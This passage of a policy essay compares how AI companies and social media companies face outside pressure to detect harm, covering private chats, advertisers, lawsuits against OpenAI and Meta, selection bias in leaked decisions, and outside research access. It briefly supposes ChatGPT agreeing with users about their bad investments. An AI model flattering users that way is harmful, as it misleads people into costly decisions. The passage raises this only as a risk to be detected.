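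Conversations with AI assistants are private, so outsiders can warn about harm less often and put less pressure on companies to look for it. Peretti could see which posts were spreading because they were public, and researchers could track YouTube's recommendations without the company's help. If ChatGPT began agreeing with thousands of users about their bad investments, nobody outside OpenAI could see it. But OpenAI has the full text of both sides of each conversation, so it is in a better position to find harm than Meta was, which had much weaker evidence of how a photo on Instagram affected a teenager.

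Business customers could apply some of that pressure. YouTube's advertisers did so in 2017 because they didn't want their brands beside extremist videos. Companies that buy an assistant have even more reason to complain because they use it themselves, but they would mostly complain about faults that affect their own work.

AI companies have also faced legal pressure sooner than social media companies did. Facebook opened in 2004, and juries didn't rule on its effects on teenagers until 2026. The first wrongful death suit against OpenAI came less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Section 230 may protect AI companies less, since a chatbot writes its own answers instead of displaying other people's posts. Biedscheid left Meta's feed algorithms alone but ordered the company to prevent romantic or sexual conversations between its chatbots and minors in New Mexico. He wrote that companies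 should expect people to use chatbots in harmful ways, which could weaken a defense that blames misuse. If AI companies expect courts to act this quickly, they have a stronger reason to test than Meta had in 2018.

### Which decisions become public

The public record probably makes social media companies look worse than they were. Suppose a company made 100 decisions in which safety might have reduced usage, and 10 were bad. If leaks and lawsuits exposed eight of the bad ones and only two of the others, 80% of the exposed decisions would be bad, compared with 10% of all decisions. Companies also publish their own accounts, which have the opposite bias.

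| Safety measure | Usage at stake | What the company did | Main public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving less weight to chains of reshares | MSI | Limited it to political and health posts, with broader changes for politics later | Leaked documents |
| Showing fewer posts that were "bad for the world" | Visits to Facebook | Adopted a weaker version | Employees and internal documents |
| Private accounts for teenagers | Monthly teenage users | Adopted it in stages, in 2021 and 2024 | Lawsuits |
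| Recommending fewer borderline videos | Watch time | Adopted it in 2019 | YouTube's announcements |
| Sending fewer notifications | Visits to Facebook | Found that usage recovered | Facebook's own account |

At Facebook, employees found a problem and proposed a solution, and the company then made adopting it depend on how it affected usage. A few well-documented cases can't show how often companies put usage first, but they do show that it can happen at a company with plenty of safety research. An AI company could likewise run an excellent test of memory and then reject the fix because it lowered user retention.

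Meta's experience may also discourage other companies from doing this research. Its presentation on teenagers drew on nearly 80 internal studies, and New Mexico used it as evidence that Meta knew about the risks. A company that had never studied the subject would have given the state less evidence. One remedy is to let outsiders do some of the research. Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep its data access program for academics and let university review boards, instead of Meta, decide which researchers qualify. A similar program for AI memory would need either users who agree to share their conversations, as Dash and colleagues' volunteers did, or realistic test accounts without anyone's private history.
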